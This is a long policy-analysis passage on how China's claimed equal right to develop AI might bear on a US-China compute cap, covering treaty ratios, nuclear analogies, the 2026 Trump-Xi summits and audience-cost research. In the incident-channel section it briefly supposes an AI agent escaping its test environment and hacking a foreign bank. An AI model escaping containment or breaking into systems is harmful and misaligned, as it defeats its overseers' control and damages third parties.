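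The case for reading the clause as "the same rules for all" rests on the three-part formula of equal rights, opportunities and rules. When the Communist Party applied the formula to private companies in 2013, it promised to abolish unreasonable regulations and remove hidden barriers, according to China Daily's *Party sets course for next decade* (2013). Xi applied it to the world economy in a 2016 speech about the G20, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the same passage, he wanted economic governance to "better reflect the new realities of the world economic landscape" and give emerging economies a bigger say. He evidently saw no conflict between equal rules and influence that grows with a country's economy.

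Several passages about developing countries support the idea of a minimum capacity. The 2025 Action Plan from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for helping the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI", and "truly" suggests that permission alone is not enough. But the plan also says that countries should develop AI "in line with their national conditions", so the capacity they need would vary. A plan that Chinese government departments issued in July 2026 calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services", according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). A country can use such services without owning the data centre. Xi's offers that month included AI application centres with six regional organisations and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, neither of which requires China to hand over many chips.

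The best evidence that an equal right means equal amounts of compute is the Shanghai Declaration's undefined phrase "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" and the ambiguous word order of the Chinese equality clause. Other wording counts against this reading. In 2024 Wang said that AI must not become a tool for "seeking unfair advantages", which makes sense only if some advantages are fair. The China-led UN General Assembly resolution of that year stresses the need to "narrow the disparities" between countries but does not call for eliminating them.

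### Testing the readings on a 5:1 treaty

Suppose the two governments signed a treaty that limited China to a fifth of America's compute. On the baseline shares, the United States has 72 units and China has 10, so China could add 4.4 units, or 44%, before it reached the limit. After that, its compute could grow only as fast as America's.

| Reading | A 5:1 treaty violates it if | A 5:1 treaty could satisfy it if |
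|---|---|---|
| Freedom from obstruction | Washington imposes the limit, or stops China from getting the chips to reach it | China accepts the limit freely and can buy or build up to it |
| The same rules for all | The treaty gives each country a different number by name | A general rule that applies alike to both produces the gap |
| Help to reach a minimum | The totals are so low that China or poorer countries fall short of basic needs | The totals are high enough and poorer countries get help |
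| Equal amounts | Always | Never |

A treaty would remove much of the problem of obstruction, because China would have consented to the limits instead of having them imposed unilaterally. Export controls would still matter, because China could not use its full legal allowance of 14.4 units if it could neither make nor buy the extra 4.4. Beijing would probably want the United States to relax the controls at least up to the limit. If Washington and Beijing enforced the treaty by restricting chip sales to everyone else, other countries could also accuse China of joining the kind of exclusive group it opposes.

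The hardest case is one in which both countries follow the same rules but start from unequal positions. A treaty could let every country keep the compute it has when the ratio of American to Chinese compute reaches 5:1, and then add 10% a year. An American official could defend this by saying that the gap came from past investment and that the treaty would treat Chinese and American data centres alike. This satisfies the demand for equal rules if the causes of the initial gap are ignored.

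Beijing would certainly ask how much of the gap is due to US chip controls, since both countries have built up nearly all their compute since the first broad controls of October 2022. Suppose that without them, ten of America's 72 units would have gone to Chinese buyers. The ratio would then be 62 to 20, or about 3:1, instead of 72 to 10, and past investment could justify only that smaller gap. The ten units are invented, and the true number could be much smaller or larger. The example shows why a Chinese negotiator might accept the principle of equal rules and still reject a freeze, which would apply to both countries equally but preserve the effects of the earlier controls.

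Whether a treaty provides a minimum capacity depends on the total compute it allows as well as the ratio between countries. At a 5:1 ratio, the United States could have 16 million H100-equivalents and China 3.2 million, which is more than the 2 million China may have held at the end of 2025. The same ratio would also allow 5 million for the United States and 1 million for China, and if China did hold 2 million, it would have to switch off half its chips. For developing countries, the important number is how much compute remains after the two largest holders take their shares. If a hundred of these countries were each guaranteed 0.1% of the world's compute, together they would need 10%, as much as China has now.

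### Why an equal amount for every country proves too much

The Initiative gives the right to all countries, whatever their size or strength. If it meant equal amounts, each of the 193 members of the United Nations would get the same quota:

100% ÷ 193 = 0.52% of the world's compute

China now has about 10%, so it would have to give up roughly 95% of its compute, and the United States would have to give up more than 99%. The two would then have equal amounts, but far less than either would consider adequate.

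Dividing the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 equally among countries would give each about 114,000. Huawei's expected production for 2026 is nearly eight times China's share. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, would get the same share as India, which would give Tuvalu about eleven chips per resident.

No Chinese official has proposed anything like this, and it would contradict China's plans to build more computing power at home. It would also conflict with the 2025 plan's aim to "avoid redundant investment and resource waste", although that phrase concerns open-source development. It would be unfair to accuse Beijing of demanding a quota that would ruin its own AI industry. But to use the clause to demand parity with Washington, Beijing would have to explain why equal amounts should apply to two countries and not to the other 191.

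### Is it a claim about equality between major powers?

Beijing may mean that China should be equal to the United States. This would fit its interest in the American lead, and some of Xi's remarks in 2026 come close to saying it. He said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he opposed placing one country's security above that of others. The second remark would make it hard for him to accept a 5:1 treaty that Washington justified by American security needs alone. But both remarks were about whose interests count, and he did not mention shares of compute.

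A right that belonged only to major powers would also clash with the Initiative's clause about equal rights regardless of size or strength. That clause would be a very odd defense of an equal split between the United States and China. If the two countries split their combined 82% equally, each would have 41%. The other 191 UN members would share 18%, an average of about 0.09% each, and China would have more than 400 times that average.

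The Initiative singles out "major countries" once, calling on them to be especially prudent about military AI. This gives them an extra duty without entitling them to anything more than other countries. To claim parity, China would need a further argument, such as one based on its population or the size of its economy, and it hasn't made one in these texts.

### The right to peaceful nuclear energy

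In nuclear policy, China already combines an equal right for everyone with a privileged position for itself. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, opened for signature in 1968) recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". It also commits them to facilitate the exchange of equipment and knowledge, with attention to the needs of developing regions. The article contains versions of the first three readings (no obstruction, no discrimination and some help), but it does not specify how much nuclear energy each party should have. Most parties have no nuclear power stations, and this is not generally seen as violating their rights.

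The same treaty treats countries unequally on weapons. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. China qualified because it had carried out its first test in 1964. The rule names no country, but the cutoff date decided who benefited. A compute treaty that froze holdings on a certain day would work the same way, this time to China's disadvantage.

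Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is good evidence that governments can assert an equal right to a technology without promising equal amounts of it, but weaker evidence that they would accept unequal limits on compute. The NPT restricts weapons and leaves countries free to build as many civilian reactors as they like, subject to inspection. A cap on national compute would restrict civilian uses too, because the same chips can serve hospitals and armies. Beijing could argue, with some justification, that such a cap goes further than the NPT does.

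The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a closer match in this respect. It limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for fifteen years and to about 5,000 working centrifuges for ten, but still affirmed Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy. China was one of the negotiating powers, and its State Council Information Office takes credit for helping to conclude the deal in the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). Beijing has therefore supported an agreement under which one country kept its equal right and accepted numerical limits that others did not have. But those limits were temporary, the agreement set no precedent for any other state under its own terms, and Chinese leaders would hardly want the public to see China in Iran's position.

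### Resolution 76/234

China extended the language of Article IV well beyond nuclear energy in UN General Assembly Resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). The resolution recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. It notes with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist. It does not mention AI, but chips and chipmaking machines are equipment.

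The right in the resolution is a right to take part in trade and exchange, so it fits freedom from obstruction much better than equal amounts of compute. The resolution also qualifies the right with the phrase "in accordance with relevant international obligations". A compute treaty that China signed would create such an obligation, so China could accept a limit without going against its own resolution.

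In another passage, the Assembly emphasised that governments can best deal with proliferation through multilateral, universal and non-discriminatory agreements. That would be harder to reconcile with a private deal between Washington and Beijing. A two-country treaty that allowed each side a different amount of compute would meet none of these criteria. A general rule open to all countries would come closer, even if it left the United States well ahead.

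Support for the resolution was fairly thin. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, so about 40% of the UN's members voted for it. When the draft passed in committee, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia. China's 2024 resolution on AI, which had softer wording and American support, had 143 co-sponsors. The difference suggests that many governments like the general idea of equal opportunity but don't want to join a dispute about export restrictions. The white paper reports that the Assembly adopted the peaceful-uses resolution again at two later sessions, by what it calls an overwhelming majority.

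### The 2025 arms control white paper

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control is the most useful official text for judging how Beijing might treat compute as a question of military power. China published earlier arms control papers in 1995 and 2005. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, the "most striking evolution" is the wider range of subjects, with a new chapter that covers AI, outer space and cyberspace.

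The AI section does not mention compute. In it, China's State Council Information Office says that military uses of AI should help maintain strategic stability and prevent arms races, and that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It wants to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" so that all countries have the right to develop and use technologies for peaceful purposes. The sentence stating this right does not use the word "equal". Because the right covers only peaceful purposes, a government that refused to sell chips for military use could claim to respect it.

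A lower compute total is easier to reconcile with China's pledge not to race than it would be with a promise to catch up. If China held a fifth of America's compute under a treaty, its leaders could tell the public that they had never sought to match the United States chip for chip. They describe China's nuclear forces in similar terms, as the minimum that national security requires. But the pledge would also let them reject any limit below what they consider the minimum, and they have not said what that is for compute.

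The paper accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" by expanding its armaments. The description clearly fits the United States, which left the two missile treaties that the paper says this country withdrew from. The accusation is not about AI, but if an American president presented a 5:1 treaty as a guarantee of permanent dominance, he would make it sound much like the superiority that Beijing condemns. Beijing could more easily defend the same numbers if both governments called them a temporary safety limit.

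The paper's strongest language about the duties of powerful countries applies only to nuclear weapons. It says the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and should make drastic cuts, and that the other nuclear powers should join the talks "when conditions are ripe". On military uses of AI, it says only that all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible.

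If Beijing applied its nuclear argument to compute, it would probably tell the United States to cut first and refuse limits on China until the gap had narrowed. That position would be a serious obstacle to a treaty that set the compute ratio at 5:1. China has lived with a smaller nuclear arsenal than America's for decades, but it has declined to sign an agreement that would lock in the difference.

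Chinese officials do claim a share of resources in the section on cyberspace, where they write that countries have the right to "jointly manage and equitably allocate foundational internet resources". Those resources would normally include things like internet addresses, and "equitably" still allows for unequal amounts. The AI section contains no similar claim about chips or data centres.

### How scholars interpret the clause

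Foreign scholars disagree mainly about whose interests the clause serves. *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (Kong 2025), a National University of Singapore paper, presents equal opportunity for developing countries as part of China's position. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* reads the equality clause as a call for open-source AI and a criticism of American technology policy. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, puts more weight on China's own needs, saying in The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* that China wants access to foreign chips, models and talent because "that is what it needs at this stage".

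In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Johanna Costigan and Kendra Schaefer doubt the promise of equality for other reasons. Costigan thinks China's economic power makes its claim to belong to the developing world increasingly hard to defend. That claim matters because the objection in resolution 76/234 is specifically to restrictions on exports to developing countries. Schaefer sees WAICO as a way to push the Global South towards Chinese technology. If she is right, Chinese help with minimum capacity would be rather like the American plan to export complete AI packages to friendly countries.

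Chinese scholars generally accept the principle but differ on the source of the inequality. Zhang Dongdong (2024), of Dalian Maritime University, contrasts China's idea of common development with a Western approach that puts some countries' development first and seeks absolute security. This contrast makes Western policy the main problem. Jiang Tianjiao, of Fudan University, stresses the lack of local infrastructure. In Yang's (2026) *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*, he argues that countries without enough compute send their data abroad for processing, so the North keeps the profits from the South's data. Ending American export controls would not fix that. His colleagues Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang (2026), in *分化的南方* ("The Divided South"), treat compute and chips as the threshold for entry and emphasise how much developing countries differ from one another.

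*大国博弈下的人工智能不平等*, an article from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, comes closest to offering a test for compute. It interprets the three parts of the formula separately: equal opportunities require shared infrastructure and technical aid, equal rules require multilateral negotiation, and equal rights require a mechanism to review the fairness of algorithms and computing power. Reviewers could in principle judge whether a 5:1 ratio was fair, but they would first have to choose which reading of "equal" to apply.

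If Gao is right that China asks for access because it needs foreign technology now, its officials will probably talk less about equal rights as Chinese chipmakers improve. If the clause is mainly about developing countries, as Kong's account suggests, Chinese officials will probably keep using it even when China has more chips than it needs, and other governments could then ask China to share the surplus.

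## What did the two governments say when they negotiated on AI in 2026?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By the end of the third meeting, their governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these commitments limits anyone's computing power. The main texts China published after the September summit leave out its claim that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. They refer instead to fairness and reciprocity between the two countries, and the White House used almost the same words.

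### Beijing in May

Both governments have used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" since it came out of the Beijing summit. In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither rival could gain by attacking first. Liu compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase.

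The White House presented the summit as practical wins based on "fairness and reciprocity". China would buy more American farm goods and aircraft, and a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment would handle disputes. In Liu's reading, Washington took stability to mean keeping competition manageable enough to bring economic and political gains. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, gave stability a much broader meaning, which included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's development path and "core interests", above all Taiwan. Liu thinks Beijing also wants Washington to stop defining the relationship mainly as strategic competition.

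The difference would matter in talks about a compute cap. In the American reading, a cap could add to stability at almost any ratio of US to Chinese compute, as long as it made a dangerous incident less likely. Liu writes that China's account was about "hierarchy, status, and rules of conduct", and a government with those concerns would also care whether the ratio placed it below the United States.

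Liu's list of the summit's results includes no agreement on AI. Because the Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive goods", she infers that it excludes AI, advanced chips and export controls. China's state radio reported that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI within the trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

### New York and the White House in September

Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York on 20 September. They discussed setting up a regular dialogue on AI, and Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the administration mainly wanted to talk to China about "avoiding shared risks".

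The two presidents met at the White House four days later. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026), Xi said that the two countries may compete in AI but can cooperate even more, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". For the first phrase, Xinhua's Chinese text has 各展所长, which is closer to "each play to its own strengths" and sounds less like an offer to share technology than the English does. The phrase for guarding against each other, 相互设防, suggests putting up defences. Xi may have had export controls in mind, but he did not mention them.

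Each government then published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, in which the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The two countries would hold the next exchange by November and set up a communication channel for SI incidents. The same dialogue and channel are seventh on Xinhua's list of eight outcomes.

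The lists use different names for the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, and did not mention a change of name. Three days after Xi left Washington, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The two governments can agree to talk without resolving this difference, but they would have to resolve it in any agreement to limit something.

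Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. If an American company's agent escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese bank, Washington would presumably report it. It is less clear whether Washington would report an agent that escaped but did no damage, and a government might hesitate to reveal that to its main rival.

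Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, without agreeing on how many weapons each side could have. They did not sign their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles until 1972. By that comparison, the US and China are at an early stage, because an AI channel does not require them to agree about compute.

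When Trump and Xi announced the channel, Trump showed little enthusiasm for further guardrails, explaining that he wanted the United States to stay ahead, according to a paraphrase in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most direct evidence of how he weighs safety measures against the US lead. He apparently thinks guardrails would reduce that lead. Rules that bind only American companies could well do so, but a limit that also binds China need not, and his remark does not cover that case.

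### Fairness and reciprocity

In September both governments said they would build the relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The American account of the May summit had mentioned only fairness and reciprocity. The White House used those two again in the title of its September fact sheet, which announced a "Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China".

Wang defined all three words when he briefed reporters at the end of the trip. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says that fairness includes rejecting zero-sum games and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". He defines reciprocity as equal sovereignty, with neither country ranked above the other and both countries' concerns given equal attention. American officials have not published comparable definitions. They tend to use "fair" and "reciprocal" about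 trade, complaining that China sells to Americans more freely than it buys from them.

Wang's definition of fairness conflicts with the stated US goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, which sounds very much like an absolute advantage. It conflicts less clearly with a particular compute ratio, because he was describing the whole relationship and did not say when an advantage becomes absolute. At 7:1, the United States has a very large lead in compute, but Chinese companies still train competitive models. A Chinese official could describe a negotiated ratio of 3:1 or even 5:1 as an advantage neither absolute nor unilateral.

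Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, told state radio that reciprocity meant balancing rights and duties, so that one side did not have all the rights and the other all the duties. A cap on China alone would not be reciprocal in this sense. A cap on both countries would impose a duty on each, but Beijing might still object if the American limit was too high to restrict anyone.

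In trade, the two governments have already turned reciprocity into a number. They agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, so each side makes a concession of the same size even though China sells the United States much more than it buys. The same principle gives strange results for compute, where the baseline is 72 units for the United States and 10 for China:

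| Equal concession | United States | China | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 10 | 7.2:1 |
| Each country removes 5 units | 67 | 5 | 13.4:1 |
| Each country removes a fifth of its compute | 57.6 | 8 | 7.2:1 |
| Each country may add 10 units | 82 | 20 | 4.1:1 |

All three deals are reciprocal in some sense. Beijing would prefer equal additions, because they shrink the ratio without the United States giving anything up. Washington would probably prefer equal percentages.

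### A UN role or a bilateral one

The two governments also disagreed about what their talks should lead to. On 28 September Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in building fairer global governance, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Kratsios, by contrast, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

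Wang made a more specific request on 23 October, when he met two American visitors at a conference near Beijing. He said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This differs from Guo's idea. If the two largest AI powers drafted rules and the rest of the world adopted them, the UN's part could be fairly small. That arrangement would also fit awkwardly with China's promise that every country should have a say. But the request shows that Beijing is willing to start with Washington, which is where any compute cap would probably have to start.

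Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the United States wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". He said the SI dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and would keep competing.

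Exchanging test methods could help each country better understand the other's warnings, because both could then test models for the same dangerous abilities in the same way. An agreement that restricted dangerous models would also need a shared way to identify them. However, Bessent was talking about methods and did not offer to exchange test results for particular models, from which each country could learn how far ahead or behind it was.

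### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi repeated the formula of respect, fairness and reciprocity, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. At the regional meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

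The most concrete result on AI came from Bessent after he returned to Washington. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Bessent described it, this agreement covers far more than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which was that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its exact scope is unclear because Bessent first said "any military decisions", then spoke of "major military actions" and a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target would break a rule covering any military decision, but might not break one limited to major operations. Bessent also did not say what a human has to do to be involved.

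BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and its phrase may be just a loose description of the military understanding. It also reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest without specifically defining it.

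The military understanding, the dialogue, the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods each place the same commitment on both countries, and neither has to accept a smaller number than the other. Bessent made a similar point when he said that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition". The two governments could therefore agree on all four without discussing who was ahead. They would have to discuss that to agree on a cap on national compute.

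In the same interview, Bessent still claimed that the United States was ahead. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on this. Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, an effort he thought was probably many years behind.

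Bessent's limit applies to the quality of each chip, so it does not set a ratio between the two countries' compute. His argument about cyberattacks is more relevant to a cap, because it gives the administration a security reason for keeping its lead, in addition to prestige and markets. A president who accepted parity in compute would have to explain how American companies could still defend against Chinese models. The president could answer that defence depends on having better models, or on finding and fixing weaknesses first, and that neither requires seven times as much compute.

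The table sets the two governments' vocabulary side by side.

| Meeting or date | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | "Fairness and reciprocity" | Competition within "proper limits"; respect for "core interests" |
| Washington, September | "Respect, fairness, and reciprocity"; no drift towards global governance | The same three words; no "unilateral absolute advantage"; a central UN role |
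| Before Shenzhen, October and November | "Balance and reciprocity"; no illusions about differences | "Globally applicable rules and standards" |
| Shenzhen, November | No global rules that constrain AI; American laboratories must keep their lead | Respect, fairness and reciprocity; human control of AI |

### Did they discuss limits on compute?

The published record gives no sign that the two governments discussed limits on compute, the size of training runs or the pace of development. In the Chinese texts from September, neither the account of the White House talks nor the list of eight outcomes mentions compute, chips or training. In 央视新闻's full text of his briefing, Wang complains that some Americans stretch the idea of national security to restrict Chinese investment and encourage "decoupling", but he does not mention chip controls by name. The American passages about SI cover the dialogue,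 the channel and the new name.

In a state radio broadcast the day after Wang's briefing, Diao, an academic, said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI's "pace and direction" (节奏和方向). Wang had used almost the same sentence in the briefing, though without those words. Diao may simply have been elaborating, but state radio aired the remark, so the subject is evidently not taboo in China.

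American officials came closer to ruling out limits, without quite doing so. Kratsios rejected global governance, and Trump rejected global regulation. Like Kratsios's 2025 speech to the Security Council, these statements leave some room for a cap agreed between Washington and Beijing. Bessent has said that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Discussing uncontrollable agents could raise the question of whether to limit the training that produces them. If so, a ceiling on each training run would come up more naturally than a cap on national totals.

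In the talks, the two governments dealt with compute mainly as a dispute over American chip controls. Before the September summit, Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura expected that loosening the controls would not be up for negotiation. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute after the November meeting. Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The United States was therefore still acting unilaterally to limit Chinese access to compute while it negotiated about incidents and testing.

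Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there. The G20 itself is unlikely to reach a compute agreement, because the United States, this year's host, has asked the group not to govern AI.

### Amodei's proposal and China's reply

The best available evidence of how Beijing might react to a limit is its response to a private proposal. On the weekend before the New York talks, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips. But he wrote that "global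 pacing will require cooperation with China".

China's Foreign Ministry replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served no one's interest. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Trump was also dismissing calls for a slowdown, arguing that more regulation could let China overtake the United States.

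In the words ABC News quotes, the ministry objected to confrontation, not to slowing down. Global Times objected to the restrictions on China. Amodei had asked for both countries to slow down and for China to remain under American controls while they did. Beijing would probably judge these two requests very differently.

The combination is unattractive to China. Suppose the two countries agreed that neither would more than double its compute in a year. The US could go from 72 units to 144 and China from 10 to 20, keeping the ratio at 7.2:1. But if export controls let China obtain only three of its ten extra units, it would end the year with 13, and the ratio would rise to about 11:1. China would have fallen further behind even though both countries had followed the same rule. Amodei's essay was about the pace of AI development, not national totals, but the same difficulty arises whenever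 one side controls the other's supplies.

There is a serious argument for keeping the controls. Parrack's conclusion that the United States can accept a slowdown depends on its having much more compute than China. If Washington gave up that lead first, a Chinese company that broke the agreement could catch up sooner, which would make the slowdown riskier for the United States. It is therefore hard to fix the proposal by dropping the controls, as Beijing would like. But the large lead that reassures Americans also gives Chinese officials a reason to see the slowdown as containment.

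One exchange over a company executive's essay is limited evidence of how Beijing would respond to an official offer. The Foreign Ministry was answering in public, nine days before Xi arrived in Washington, and the United States had offered nothing in return. A president could make a similar proposal privately, describe it as a joint safety measure and offer some relief from the controls, though Chinese officials might still refuse.

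## How firmly do public positions bind each government?

If Trump offered China a compute cap, his critics would quote his promise of "unchallenged" dominance. If Xi accepted a cap that left China far behind, people could ask why he had not insisted on the equal right to develop AI. Whether either leader would care depends on who at home could punish him for the change and would want to. Survey experiments suggest that leaders lose support when they go back on their word, but that a good explanation can remove most or all of the loss. The record on AI chips since 2025 suggests that both governments have such explanations ready.

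### Audience costs

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the penalty a leader faces at home for going back on a public commitment. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) uses the idea to explain how rivals in a crisis learn what the other side really wants. Any government can say it will fight over an island, even if it is bluffing. But if voters punish leaders who drop public threats, a bluffing leader has a reason to keep quiet, so the rival can learn something from a public threat. In Fearon's model, each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

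The same reasoning applies to a compute ratio. Suppose a president has said publicly that the United States will never accept less than 5:1. If breaking that promise would lose more support than an agreement at 4:1 would gain, the president will not sign at 4:1, and Beijing has good reason to believe the promise. It may even help the United States, because Chinese negotiators then have to offer 5:1 or go without a deal. Governments therefore have an incentive to demand more in public than they need.

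This is less obviously possible in a one-party state. In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, Li and Chen (2018) take three conditions from earlier research: people at home must be able to punish the leader, they must dislike backing down, and foreigners must be able to see both. Those people need not be voters, since Fearon also counted rival ministers and politburos as audiences. Senior party officials can abandon a leader who embarrasses them, although Xi's control of the party probably makes this harder than it was under his predecessors.

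Street protests can also bind Beijing to a position. Weiss (2013) argued in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that Chinese leaders find nationalist protests risky both to allow and to repress, so foreign governments can learn something from the choice. Allowing a protest makes it more dangerous for Beijing to concede. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, Chubb (2026) extends the argument to online anger, which he says helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of Scarborough Shoal in 2012.

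Potter and Baum (2010) raise a serious difficulty for this account. In *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, they argue that audience costs require a free press, because otherwise the public cannot reliably find out how a leader's foreign policy has turned out. Chinese state media could report the safety terms of a compute agreement and leave out the ratio, much as Xinhua left "super intelligence" out of its list of results from the September summit.

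### Experiments on American and Chinese citizens

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises, since a leader who expects strong public disapproval for backing down will avoid making the threat. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, measured them with an experiment. American adults read about a country that invades its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to send troops and then did not. The United States stays out of the conflict in both stories, so any difference in approval comes from the broken threat. Breaking the threat raised disapproval by 16 points. When the president had sent troops, lost some of them and then given up, the increase was 32 points.

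In 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz added an explanation for backing down to the scenario. In their experiment, 33% of Americans approved of a president who stayed out from the start, and 39% approved of one who made a threat and dropped it after receiving new information. The gap is not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that the explanation removed the penalty for backing down. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) found a larger effect in *Backing Out or Backing In?*. Approval was 51% for staying out, 29% for dropping a threat without explanation, and 65% for dropping it because new intelligence suggested the conflict was not in US interests and military experts agreed.

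Levy and colleagues also tested the opposite reversal, in which a president promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. The political penalty was only about half as large. One explanation they suggest is that the president who made a threat had specified what would trigger American action, so the failure to act was easy to recognise. If that is right, a president who had promised a 10:1 lead would face a much larger penalty for a 5:1 lead than one who had promised dominance.

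Trump does not seem to be exempt. Three political scientists, Miles Evers, Aleksandr Fisher and Steven Schaaf, ran a similar experiment in January 2017 and described it in *If Trump backs down from his latest Iran threat* (Good Authority). Democrats and Republicans disapproved equally when he dropped a threat, but neither disapproved when he cited "new intelligence". Their later article, *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), adds that he could reduce the disapproval by saying that backing down was in America's interest. They had not tested what happens when members of Congress or the other country's leaders dispute his explanation, as they almost certainly would over a compute cap.

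Li and Chen repeated Tomz's experiment in China in 2014 and found a slightly smaller effect. Unlike in the United States, public disapproval did not rise steadily the further the government went before backing down. Backing down after a verbal threat drew about as much disapproval as backing down after a deployment with Chinese casualties, while backing down after a show of force without casualties drew less. They concluded that Chinese leaders may have more room for manoeuvre than democratic ones.

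They also worried that a story about driving an invader out of a third country was unrealistic for China, so in 2015 they tried one in which Beijing promises to join a UN peacekeeping mission. Disapproval rose by 7 points if China never sent the troops and by 10 if it sent them and withdrew early. Of those who disapproved of the broken promise and gave a usable reason, 62% mentioned China's international reputation.

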